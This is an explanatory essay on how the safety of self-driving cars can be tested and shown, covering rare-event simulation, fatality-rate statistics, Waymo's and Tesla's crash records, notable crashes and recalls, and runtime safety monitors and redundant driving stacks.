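Suppose one merge in 10,000 involves a car that arrives at a dangerous moment, and the autopilot crashes in 2 per cent of those merges and in no others. The true rate is two crashes per million merges, so a million ordinary simulations would produce about two. Now suppose the testers run only 10,000 simulations but make half of them dangerous. They can expect 100 crashes in the 5,000 dangerous merges. Dangerous merges are 5,000 times as common in the tests as on the road, so each crash counts as 1/5,000. The estimate is

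100 × (1/5,000) ÷ 10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁶

which is the correct rate, from a hundredth of the simulations.

The method depends on knowing how common the danger is. If it actually occurs in one merge in 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and the simulations would not reveal the mistake. The testers also have to know which situations are dangerous. Each ordinary merge in this example counts about double, so a single unexpected crash among them would raise the estimate a hundredfold. Weighting also can't correct for conditions the tests leave out altogether, such as fog.

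Another method, subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. Testers might estimate how often two cars come within ten metres of each other, how often cars that get that close then come within two metres, and how often those cars then collide. If each step has a one-in-a-hundred chance, the chance of a collision is one in a million, but the testers only have to wait for one-in-a-hundred events.

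### When the simulator is wrong

Running more simulations reduces the error due to chance but doesn't correct errors in the simulator. For example, CARLA's own autopilot stops from 15 metres per second in 15.8 metres, an average deceleration of about 7 m/s². A real car can do that with good tyres on a dry road. If rain limits its deceleration to 4 m/s², the car needs 28 metres to stop and can crash in a case that the autopilot passed in every simulation.

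Errors in the images are harder to calculate. If the simulator never draws low sun on a wet road, the tests can't show how the network responds to it. A test can also produce a failure that wouldn't happen on the road, as when a network mistakes an odd-looking simulated shadow for a pedestrian but would handle a real shadow correctly. Image errors matter most for end-to-end autopilots, because all their driving decisions are based on the images.

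A third problem is the simulated traffic, because most tests surround one autopilot with scripted cars. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a self-driving car avoids a scripted car, but two self-driving cars with the same starting points and destinations react to each other and collide. Their tool, EVITA, searches for situations in which a few self-driving cars make one another change course in as many different ways as possible. They tried it on Apollo and on a motion planner called FrenetiX, and report that it produced a wider variety of interactions than DoppelTest.

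Critical configuration testing has the reverse weakness, since every moving car in it runs the same autopilot. This makes blame easy to assign, but the tests only show how an autopilot behaves around copies of itself. A human driver might brake earlier when InterFuser pulls out 7.5 metres ahead, or might not be watching the road.

A company can measure some of these errors by repeating a sample of its simulated cases on a test track. If the real car regularly needs two metres more to stop than the simulated one, engineers can correct the simulator and run the cases again. A hundred track runs are enough to expose an error of that size, but far too few to confirm a simulated crash rate of two in a million, because a car that crashed a thousand times as often would still probably complete all hundred without a crash.

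## Can the record on public roads show that a self-driving car is safe?

A large self-driving taxi fleet drives a million miles in a couple of days, far more than a company could manage on a test track, and the evidence from those miles doesn't depend on a simulator being accurate. But fatal crashes are rare. About one person dies for every 91 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet can drive for years without a death and still be more dangerous than ordinary drivers.

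### How many miles without a death?

Suppose deaths occur at a constant rate of λ per mile, and that one death doesn't make another more or less likely. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−λn). To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet's death rate is below λ, its owner needs a record so clean that a fleet with rate λ would match it only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

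NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the American rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so the fleet needs about 272 million miles without a death. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 294 million miles. The 2025 figure is the better one to use because the early months usually have lower rates than the rest of the year.

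Each death increases the distance a fleet must drive to support the same claim, to about 431 million miles after one death and about 572 million after two. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving 272 million miles without a death, because it would average 1.5 deaths over that distance.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did this calculation for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, using the death rate for 2013. They got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a human-level death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, over which there would be 96 deaths. A company that wanted an 80 per cent chance of showing a 20 per cent improvement on human drivers would need about 11 billion miles, which matches the estimate that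 Li and colleagues cite. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release.

Fleets have since grown far beyond what Kalra and Paddock assumed. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in their calculation. But it drove nearly all of those miles in a service already open to the public, so their point about proof before release still holds.

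People have also died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Neither death looks like the Waymo's fault, but the national rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include these too.

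The comparison also needs matching units. If two cars drive 100 miles each and then collide, killing one person, the national method gives one death in 200 miles, but the owner of either car would count one fatal crash in 100 miles. The 1.10 figure is therefore too strict a benchmark for a company that counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Waymo has published a separate benchmark for fatal crashes, but says it hasn't yet driven far enough to use it.

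### How does that compare with one failure in 100 million hours?

Sifakis's standard for safety-critical tasks is around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour of operation. If American drivers average 30 miles per hour, their rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or one death every three million hours, which is 33 times his figure. To demonstrate 10⁻⁸ by driving alone, a fleet would need to drive 300 million hours, or nine billion miles, without a failure.

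The failure rate and the death rate count different events. Most failures of a driving system kill nobody, as when a car runs a red light at an empty junction, and people also die in crashes where no system failed. If a fleet failed once in 100 million hours and one failure in ten killed somebody, its failures would cause deaths at about 1/330 of the present rate. Sifakis's standard is therefore much stricter than matching human drivers. At 30 miles per hour, Waymo's total mileage amounts to about nine million hours of driving, far too few to confirm that standard even if its cars had never failed.

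### What Waymo's record does support

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can learn about them from far fewer miles. Waymo's figures to June 2026 work out as follows:

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
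| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and include crashes that were someone else's fault. The ranges come from a standard rare-event calculation that treats the human rate as exact, so they account only for chance. They would be wider if they also allowed for errors in the human benchmark.

To build that benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its taxis run. They include only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. They then give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. Finally, they raise the injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

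Without this last adjustment, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74 per cent fewer. Waymo does not make this adjustment for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, though people probably fail to report some of those too.

Almost half of the difference in injury crashes between Waymo's cars and human drivers comes from junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. Waymo's cars also had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers. The difference is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's total.

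Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, the most recent of which covers the first 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that paper's results as 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes, close to the current figures. That peer review didn't cover the roughly 215 million miles driven since then.

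The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, has also compared insurance claims from third parties, which depend more on who was at fault. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than drivers in general. It had 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of Waymo's cars can't explain much of the gap.

### Have outsiders confirmed it?

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research group funded by American insurers, published its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The analysis compared 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles from 2021 to 2024, according to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash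 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reports that the injury-crash rate was 81 per cent lower, almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40 per cent less often. The Waymo was therefore probably in front in many of the rear-end crashes on its record. Braking unexpectedly can contribute to such crashes, but by these figures Waymo's cars are still hit from behind less often than human-driven ones.

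IIHS analysed the crashes independently, but it used the reports that Waymo files with NHTSA. It also had to judge which of 736 reported crashes were serious enough for a human driver to report. According to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, it chose 22 per cent, and only 64 crashes happened while the car was driving itself. Judging minor scrapes differently could noticeably change the 68 per cent figure.

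The IIHS and Waymo analyses both show that Waymo has far fewer crashes than human drivers overall, but their results for individual cities are less reliable and not a good basis for ranking the cities. IIHS found 71 per cent fewer crashes in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. Waymo's injury figures show the opposite pattern, with reductions of 65 per cent in Los Angeles and 90 per cent in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain IIHS's San Francisco result. If drivers there seldom report minor crashes, the human record looks better than it is. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

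Streetsblog USA complains that the average human driver is too low a standard. The average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while looking at a phone, and nobody would accept a taxi driver who did so. Waymo replies that it is measuring a change from present conditions, and that no one records how many miles sober drivers travel.

A rough calculation suggests that Waymo would still have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers if crashes involving alcohol were left out of the human total. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is a factor in 41 per cent of American fatal crashes. Removing 41 per cent of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers leaves 34, and Waymo's 3 are still 91 per cent fewer. Alcohol's share of serious-injury crashes in these cities may be different, but it would have to be much higher to change the conclusion.

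The stronger criticisms concern what the record leaves out. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's comparison omits freeways, and none of its five areas gets much snow. The comparison also omits crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because the human figures come from police records, which leave out vehicles that weren't touched. For example, it doesn't count a crash in which a Waymo stops suddenly, the car behind it stops in time, and a third car hits the second. A Waymo that blocks a junction for an hour isn't counted either, because that isn't a crash.

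IIHS's president, David Harkey, says the results show that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and that the federal reporting system isn't good enough for monitoring the cars as they spread. This is a fair summary of the evidence on injuries in the places where Waymo has driven most.

### Why can't Tesla's figures be compared with Waymo's?

Tesla also publishes a safety record. In late 2025 it claimed that cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) travelled about five million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. That would be an 86 per cent reduction in major collisions per mile, slightly larger than Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in airbag crashes.

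But Tesla's figure covers the car and an attentive driver together. Suppose the software alone would have a major collision every 50,000 miles, and drivers prevent 99 out of every 100. The combined record would show one major collision every five million miles, even though the software alone would have them about 14 times as often as the average person. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether the real numbers are anything like this. The published figure is equally consistent with a nearly perfect system that rarely needs help and a poor one with good supervisors.

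Owners also decide when to use the system. A driver who turns it off in heavy rain, or before a junction it has handled badly before, removes those miles from its record. Tesla counts a crash if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it, which includes crashes that follow a last-moment handover but not those that follow an earlier one. Teslas are also newer than the average American car, with better brakes and automatic emergency braking, so some of the difference would remain even if their owners never used Full Self-Driving.

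Tesla's figures could be evidence of how safely people drive with the system's help. To predict what would happen without a supervisor, the company would need to record every time a driver took over and work out whether the car would otherwise have crashed. Waymo's figures don't have this problem, because nobody was in the driver's seat.

### Four failures that an average hides

A crash rate does not show how the crashes happened. Two fleets with the same rate could need completely different repairs, and either could have a fault that appears only in conditions it has rarely driven in.

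On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, so she was about 110 metres away when it detected her. A car braking at 7 m/s² from that speed stops in 28 metres.

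Uber's software classified the pedestrian first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving across the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to prevent needless hard stops. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and the safety driver was looking at her phone.

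The modular architecture partly explains this, because the car lost information between perception and prediction. An end-to-end network that never assigned labels might have avoided that mistake, but investigators would have had more trouble tracing any mistakes it did make. Architecture doesn't explain the one-second delay or the choice to rely on a single, badly supervised safety driver. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor. The same design had added to Uber's total of successful miles on every earlier trip when nobody crossed in the wrong place.

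**Tesla's Autopilot, 2018.** Walter Huang was killed in a crash on a freeway in Mountain View, California, while using Autopilot, Tesla's supervised system for steering and speed control. Autopilot steered his car out of its lane and towards the end of a concrete barrier, accelerating from 62 to about 71 miles per hour. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the limits of the system's lane-keeping and Huang's distraction, probably by a game on his phone. It also found that Tesla did too little to check that drivers were paying attention.

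The car's data showed that Autopilot had steered the same way at the same place before, and that Huang had corrected it. Measured by crashes per mile, that earlier trip was a success. The crash is evidence against relying on a person to watch a system that usually works, whichever way engineers built it. Autopilot was not an end-to-end system in 2018, so the crash doesn't count against that design. The problem continued with newer software. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

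On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm what it saw before proceeding, and the blackout produced more requests than the workers could answer promptly.

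Waits grow long when requests arrive even slightly faster than staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, cars get an answer almost at once. If 60 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, so a car that stops after half an hour has 600 others ahead of it and waits 15 minutes.

Sifakis attributes the jam to the cars' optimisation algorithms. If Waymo's account is right, most of the trouble came from a cautious procedure and too few people to support it, so cars with a different driving network might have stopped in the same places. Waymo has an interest in defending its software, but its account is also unflattering, since it admits that the cars needed help and couldn't get it. The company said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The injury figures couldn't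 have warned anyone of this problem, because on ordinary days the cars' requests for help arrive a few at a time.

**Waymo's recalls, 2026.** On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio slowed down but still drove into floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. According to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that might be impassable. The problem affected up to 3,791 cars across two generations of Waymo's system, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026).

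Perception seems to have worked here, at least well enough to identify a possible flood. The fault was in what the car did next, and either a hand-written rule or a learned planner could have caused it. The Next Web (2026) reports that, as a stopgap, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. This shrank the operational design domain (ODD) while engineers worked on the software.

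A further letter from NHTSA (2026) describes a second recall, which Waymo filed in June for 3,871 cars that might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that driving at speed in such a zone makes a collision more likely. A car could enter a closed zone because it failed to recognise the closure, or because it recognised the closure and planned a path through it anyway. The recall description fits both explanations, so it doesn't show whether the architecture caused the problem.

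Neither fault could have affected Waymo's published injury rates much, because the comparison leaves out freeways and San Antonio isn't among its five areas. The recalls are a good sign in one respect, since Waymo found and reported both problems. They also show that a company can have an excellent record over a quarter of a billion miles without having settled what its cars should do about a flooded road.

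### How much do old miles count for new software?

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. It says that splitting them up would leave too few in each group for useful statistics, that recent driving makes up most of the total, and that it tests each release separately before launch. Waymo is right that the groups would be too small, but combining the miles can hide a bad release.

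Suppose a company drives 250 million miles at 0.6 injury crashes per million, and then 20 million miles with new software at 3.0 per million. The old software has 150 crashes and the new software has 60, which gives an overall rate of 0.78 per million miles. The new software has five times the injury crash rate of the old and is only slightly better than human drivers. Yet the company's overall rate is still 79 per cent below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77, compared with 84 per cent before the new software.

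A big fleet could quickly detect a release that raised its crash rate by looking only at the miles driven since the release. Waymo (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles by the end of March, which means it drove about 50 million in the previous three months, or four million a week. At its current crash rate, it would have about 11 injury crashes in four weeks. If a release doubled that rate, it would have about 21, and the company would probably notice.

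A company could not detect a doubling of serious injuries from four weeks of driving. At a rate of three serious injuries per 271 million miles, its cars would average 0.2 in that time, and a release twice as dangerous would average 0.4. Most months would have none with either release. By the time the company had driven far enough to tell the difference, it would have replaced the software several times. It can therefore learn a good deal from road miles about the risk of the worst crashes in its cars generally, but very little about that risk in the version it is running now.

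### Does a good record in Phoenix carry over to Atlanta?

Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in both the Atlanta area and Los Angeles, but only the Los Angeles figure is strong evidence that its cars are safer. Over the 8.6 million miles Waymo had driven in the Atlanta area, human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes, and cars no safer than human drivers would have had a 15 per cent chance of having none. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten, and the chance of having none would have been less than one in 10,000 for cars no safer than them.

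Waymo's record in other cities should count when judging its safety in Atlanta. Cars brake and pedestrians cross roads in much the same way everywhere, and Waymo's injury rate is low in all five areas, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's consistently low rate is a fairly good reason to expect a low rate in a sixth city with similar streets and weather.

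The argument is weaker for conditions that the first five cities rarely have. A hundred million dry miles in Phoenix contain almost no information about floods in Texas, and no number of miles in those five cities would show how the cars handle a week of snow. A company can still learn about ordinary injuries in a new city fairly soon. Over two million miles, drivers at the human benchmark would have seven or eight injury crashes, while cars that matched Waymo's record elsewhere would have one or two, which is usually enough to tell them apart. Waymo's whole fleet drives that far in half a week. If it doesn't rain during those miles, however, the company will learn nothing about how its cars handle flooded roads.

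## Can a separately built safety layer make a learned driver trustworthy?

Waymo's car in San Antonio seems to have detected that the road might be flooded, but only slowed down. A short rule that overrode the planner, such as "stop before any lane that might be impassable", could have kept it out of the water, though it might also have stopped the car at every large puddle. Engineers can check such a rule far more thoroughly than they can check a network, so many of them want to let a network drive and have simpler software step in when the network is about to do something dangerous.

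### Who decides, the network or the rules?

In the hybrid that Sifakis and Harel favour, model-based software makes the decisions at three levels. The lowest keeps the car on its path and away from obstacles, the middle handles manoeuvres such as overtaking, and the top follows the route. Engineers can then prove properties of one level at a time, but getting the levels to work together is harder. The best-known design of this type comes from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, but Sifakis and Harel doubt that anyone has fully applied it beyond modest demonstrations.

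This hybrid gives up learned judgement about when to go, which is one of the main attractions of end-to-end driving. Runtime assurance preserves that judgement. The learned driver proposes a path, and a monitor checks it against a few essential conditions, such as not pulling out in front of an approaching car. If the path breaks a condition, a switch hands control to a trusted controller, which only has to keep the car safe and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The learned driver regains control once its paths are acceptable again. If engineers write the conditions in temporal logic, existing tools can generate the monitor.

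Sifakis and Harel present runtime assurance as an extension of Simplex, an older design for tolerating faults. They describe Simplex as putting a system into a fail-safe state and shutting it down, whereas runtime assurance keeps it running. Other engineers also use the name Simplex for designs in which the simple controller keeps operating the machine, so the two are not clearly distinct.

The pattern works very well for some machines. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check the drone's position and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, so nobody has to trust the AI that flies it. A car on a public road doesn't have a block of space reserved for it.

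### The last moment when switching works

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting on a side road to cross a main road, with its front bumper 3 metres short of the nearest lane. A car in that lane is approaching from 50 metres away at 20 m/s (72 km/h), so it will arrive in 2.5 seconds. The learned driver misjudges the other car's speed and sets off, accelerating at 2 m/s². If nothing intervenes, the ego vehicle will be blocking the lane when the other car arrives.

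The trusted controller can brake at 6 m/s², but the brakes take hold 0.3 seconds after the monitor's decision, and the car keeps accelerating until then. If the brakes take hold T seconds after the car sets off, it has travelled T² metres and is moving at 2T metres per second. It then travels another (2T)²/12 metres before stopping, for a total of 4T²/3 metres. To keep this within three metres, T can be at most 1.5 seconds, so the monitor has to decide within 1.2 seconds of the car setting off.

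| Monitor decides after | Brakes take hold after | Where the front bumper stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.8 s | 2.1 m short of the lane |
| 1.0 s | 1.3 s | 0.7 m short of the lane |
| 1.2 s | 1.5 s | At the edge of the lane |
| 1.4 s | 1.7 s | 0.9 m into the lane |
| 1.6 s | 1.9 s | 1.8 m into the lane |

The monitor therefore has to switch before a collision looks certain. If it runs ten times a second, each check has to establish that the trusted controller could still stop the car if it took over at the next check. The learned driver keeps control at 1.1 seconds, because a takeover at 1.2 seconds would still be in time. The monitor switches at 1.2 seconds, because 1.3 would be too late. If rain limits braking to 3 m/s², the deadline for switching is about 1.04 seconds, and a monitor that still uses the dry-road braking figure will leave the car 75 centimetres into the lane.

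Rejecting the path at the outset would be safer, but the learned driver revises its path many times a second and corrects many bad-looking paths before they become dangerous. After half a second, the car has moved only 25 centimetres and may just be edging forward to see past a parked van.

Once the deadline has passed, braking may be the wrong response. Suppose the other car started 65 metres away and the monitor decides at 1.6 seconds. Braking would stop the ego vehicle 1.8 metres into the other car's lane. Accelerating at 4 m/s² would get it across with about 0.15 seconds to spare, assuming a 4.5-metre car and a 3.5-metre lane. A trusted controller that can choose between braking and accelerating handles more situations, but is more complicated and harder to verify.

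### What happened when researchers added a safety layer

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety layer to three end-to-end systems in the CARLA simulator. Its monitor predicts where the self-driving car and other road users will be over the next three seconds, draws a box around each, enlarges the boxes to allow for error, and checks whether they overlap. It also checks for missed stop signs and red lights, and for a car that has stopped for no good reason. In the settings that worked best for UniAD, one of the three systems, the safety layer takes over when four of the last five checks show a collision or a missed signal ahead. Its own controller then steers around fixed obstacles and sets the speed with a standard car-following formula. The learned driver regains control after 20 checks in a row find no problem.

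These are the results on 220 short routes full of hazards:

| System | Routes completed without a violation: alone | With the layer | With the layer and perfect information | Collisions per km: alone | With the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 15% | 33% | 39% | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| UniAD | 14% | 40% | 52% | 10.7 | 4.9 |
| VAD | 17% | 39% | 45% | 10.7 | 5.2 |

Wang and colleagues report that the layer prevented 64 per cent of violations overall. That is a large improvement, but the cars still crashed about once every 200 metres. None of the systems completed any of 20 longer routes without a violation, with or without the layer. The layer also raised the success rate of Apollo, the modular stack, from 13 to 37 per cent, so it doesn't only help learned drivers.

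About 36 per cent of the takeovers were needless, meaning that no violation would have occurred within three seconds. With perfect information about the surroundings, 31 per cent were still needless, so poor perception explains only a small part of the problem. Wang and colleagues made the boxes larger in a trial with UniAD on ten routes. The monitor still caught every violation, but 57 per cent of its takeovers were needless, and the share of routes completed without a violation fell from 60 to 20 per cent.

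Needless takeovers matter even more for a good driver, because it makes so few real mistakes. Suppose a learned driver would crash once in a million kilometres, and a monitor prevents nine in ten of those crashes but also brakes hard for nothing once every 1,000 kilometres. That makes 1,000 needless stops per million kilometres. If one in 500 of them leads to a crash from behind, the monitor causes two crashes for every 0.9 it prevents. To reduce crashes overall, it would have to brake needlessly less than once in about 2,200 kilometres. (The crashes it causes might be milder, which would count in its favour.)

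Speed is another weakness. Each check took about 365 milliseconds, mostly to build an overhead view from the camera images, and UniAD took 535 milliseconds to produce a path. The simulation advanced in steps of 50 milliseconds, so the simulated traffic evidently waited for the software. On a road, four checks in a row would take nearly 1.5 seconds, too long to handle the car in the side road. A faster computer would help by building the overhead view sooner, since the check took only 4 milliseconds when the simulator supplied that view.

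The takeover controller also needed more than the car-following formula. In the ten-route trial, UniAD had about 12 collisions per kilometre when the controller used only that formula, and none once the controller also planned detours and slowed for everything the monitor expected the car to hit. Wang and colleagues offer a proof that their controller keeps the car safe, but the proof assumes accurate perception and an accurate model of the car's motion. They also set the controller's braking parameter to 20 m/s², roughly twice what ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road, so the proof would need a lower figure to apply to a real car.

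### How NVIDIA, Mobileye and Waymo do it

The Mercedes-Benz CLA already runs two NVIDIA driving stacks, one end-to-end and one classical, according to Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. NVIDIA says on its product page that the classical stack has its own safety-certified perception, so it could in principle detect a pedestrian that the network misses. At a conference in September 2026, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun said that each stack produces a path and an arbitration layer evaluates both and picks one in real time, according to a sponsored Japanese-language report from 日経ビジネス電子版, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026). At the same conference, Yuji Fujita of PwC Consulting called combinations of rules and end-to-end AI the mainstream design.

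The hard part is deciding what to do when the stacks disagree. At the main road, the learned stack might plan to cross at once while the classical stack plans to wait. If the arbitration layer always picks the more cautious path, the car will make every unnecessary stop that either stack plans. If it usually picks the network's path, the car loses protection in the cases where the classical stack is most useful. NVIDIA's public descriptions don't make clear which of these its layer is closer to. The CLA won a Euro NCAP safety award for 2025, but Euro NCAP tests crash protection and features such as emergency braking, so the award is little evidence of how well the arbitration works.

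According to Mobileye's *When It Comes to AV Safety Experience Counts*, the company builds a camera-only system separate from its other sensing system because it considers fusing all the sensors good for comfort but bad for safety. Each system makes its own model of the surroundings, and RSS, the company's rule-based model of safe distances, limits what the car may do.

Mobileye presented a design called Primary-Guardian-Fallback in January 2025, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. The primary plans a path, and if the guardian rejects it, the car follows the fallback's path instead. An error in only one part does no harm. If the primary plans a bad path, the guardian rejects it. If the guardian rejects a good path, the fallback still has a safe one, and if only the fallback is wrong, the car doesn't use its path. Errors in any two parts can cause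 a crash, so if each part errs independently with probability p, the chance of failure is about 3p².

Mobileye relies on this redundancy for rare errors that testers can't reproduce. It expects engineers to find and remove repeatable errors, such as failing to recognise a baby lying on the road. That distinction is sensible, because a repeatable error may well affect all three parts.

Wang and colleagues note that Waymo's cars have backup hardware that can take over immediately after a fault, in addition to the separate system that checks each path. This protects against a broken computer but not against a bad decision, because a second computer running the same network will produce the same decision.

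### How much does a second system help?

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) applies the usual redundancy calculation to sensing. Two independent channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours (10⁻⁴ per hour) would both fail in a given hour with probability 10⁻⁸.

Now let a share β of each channel's failures come from causes that disable both. The probability that both fail in the same hour is about

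β × 10⁻⁴ + ((1 − β) × 10⁻⁴)²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both fail in the same hour |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ |

If 1 per cent of failures are shared, the pair fails a hundred times as often as the simple calculation predicts, and nearly all of its failures come from the shared causes. Making each channel ten times more reliable would then improve the pair only tenfold, instead of a hundredfold. The table also understates the relative importance of shared failures, because it counts independent failures at different times within the hour as if they coincided. If each failure lasts one second, two independent ones overlap only about 6 × 10⁻¹² times per hour, while a shared one affects both channels at once.

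Some shared causes are physical. Low sun can blind every camera on one side of the car, and heavy spray can degrade both cameras and lidar. Others come from development. If two teams train their networks on the same recordings, both networks may lack examples of a person crawling. If the same software labelled both sets of training images, both networks learn its mistakes. The two systems may also share a map that shows a closed road as open, or a requirement that omits pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

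Independence would also greatly reduce testing. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* puts the data needed to validate a conventional system at hundreds of millions of hours. Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for each channel takes only about 30,000 hours. But in that time, a pair with a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour would have only a 3 per cent chance of failing together, so engineers couldn't tell it from a pair that achieves 10⁻⁸. Confirming even 10⁻⁶ directly would take about three million hours.

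Bloomfield and Rushby call the multiplication naive for this reason. Validating independence isn't feasible, and there is little reason to expect it, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. They accept that two different systems are usually more reliable than one, but doubt that anyone can say by how much in a particular case. Mobileye's two systems use different sensors, which is a better basis for independence than feeding two networks from the same cameras, since glare doesn't affect radar. But both systems could still misread the same scene.

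### A pedestrian whom the monitor can't see

A monitor can also fail because it depends on the system it checks. If perception misses a pedestrian and the monitor uses the same list of objects, the monitor will accept a path that hits her. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of several proposed safety layers that check only the car's actions. Giving the monitor its own perception helps if that perception detects the pedestrian.

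One alternative is a guard that doesn't use learning, such as a radar connected to the brakes. It only needs to detect something solid in the way, not identify it as a pedestrian. But its responses are crude. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the main system identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the guard brakes hard because it can't tell a box from a boulder. Existing emergency braking also covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which it was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side collisions at junctions, the kind that threatens the car in the side road.

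Engineers could design a guard for that junction using a sideways-facing radar. Radar measures speed directly, so the guard could stop the car from setting off whenever something fast is approaching. It would also hold the car back for vehicles that are about to turn off, so the engineers would have to decide how many needless waits to accept.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend layers, as in a nuclear power station, where a limiting system corrects most problems before the emergency shutdown has to act. In a car, a learned safety system with different perception would intervene early and gently, for example by changing lanes to avoid the box, so the conventional guard would rarely have to act. They also suggest several conventional guards for different conditions, such as radar and emergency braking in dense traffic, and longer-range cameras and speed control on motorways. This is the most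 convincing version of the safety layer, because it doesn't require one device to be both simple and perceptive. The design still depends on the last guard detecting every serious hazard, and nobody has shown that a guard without learning can do that on city streets.

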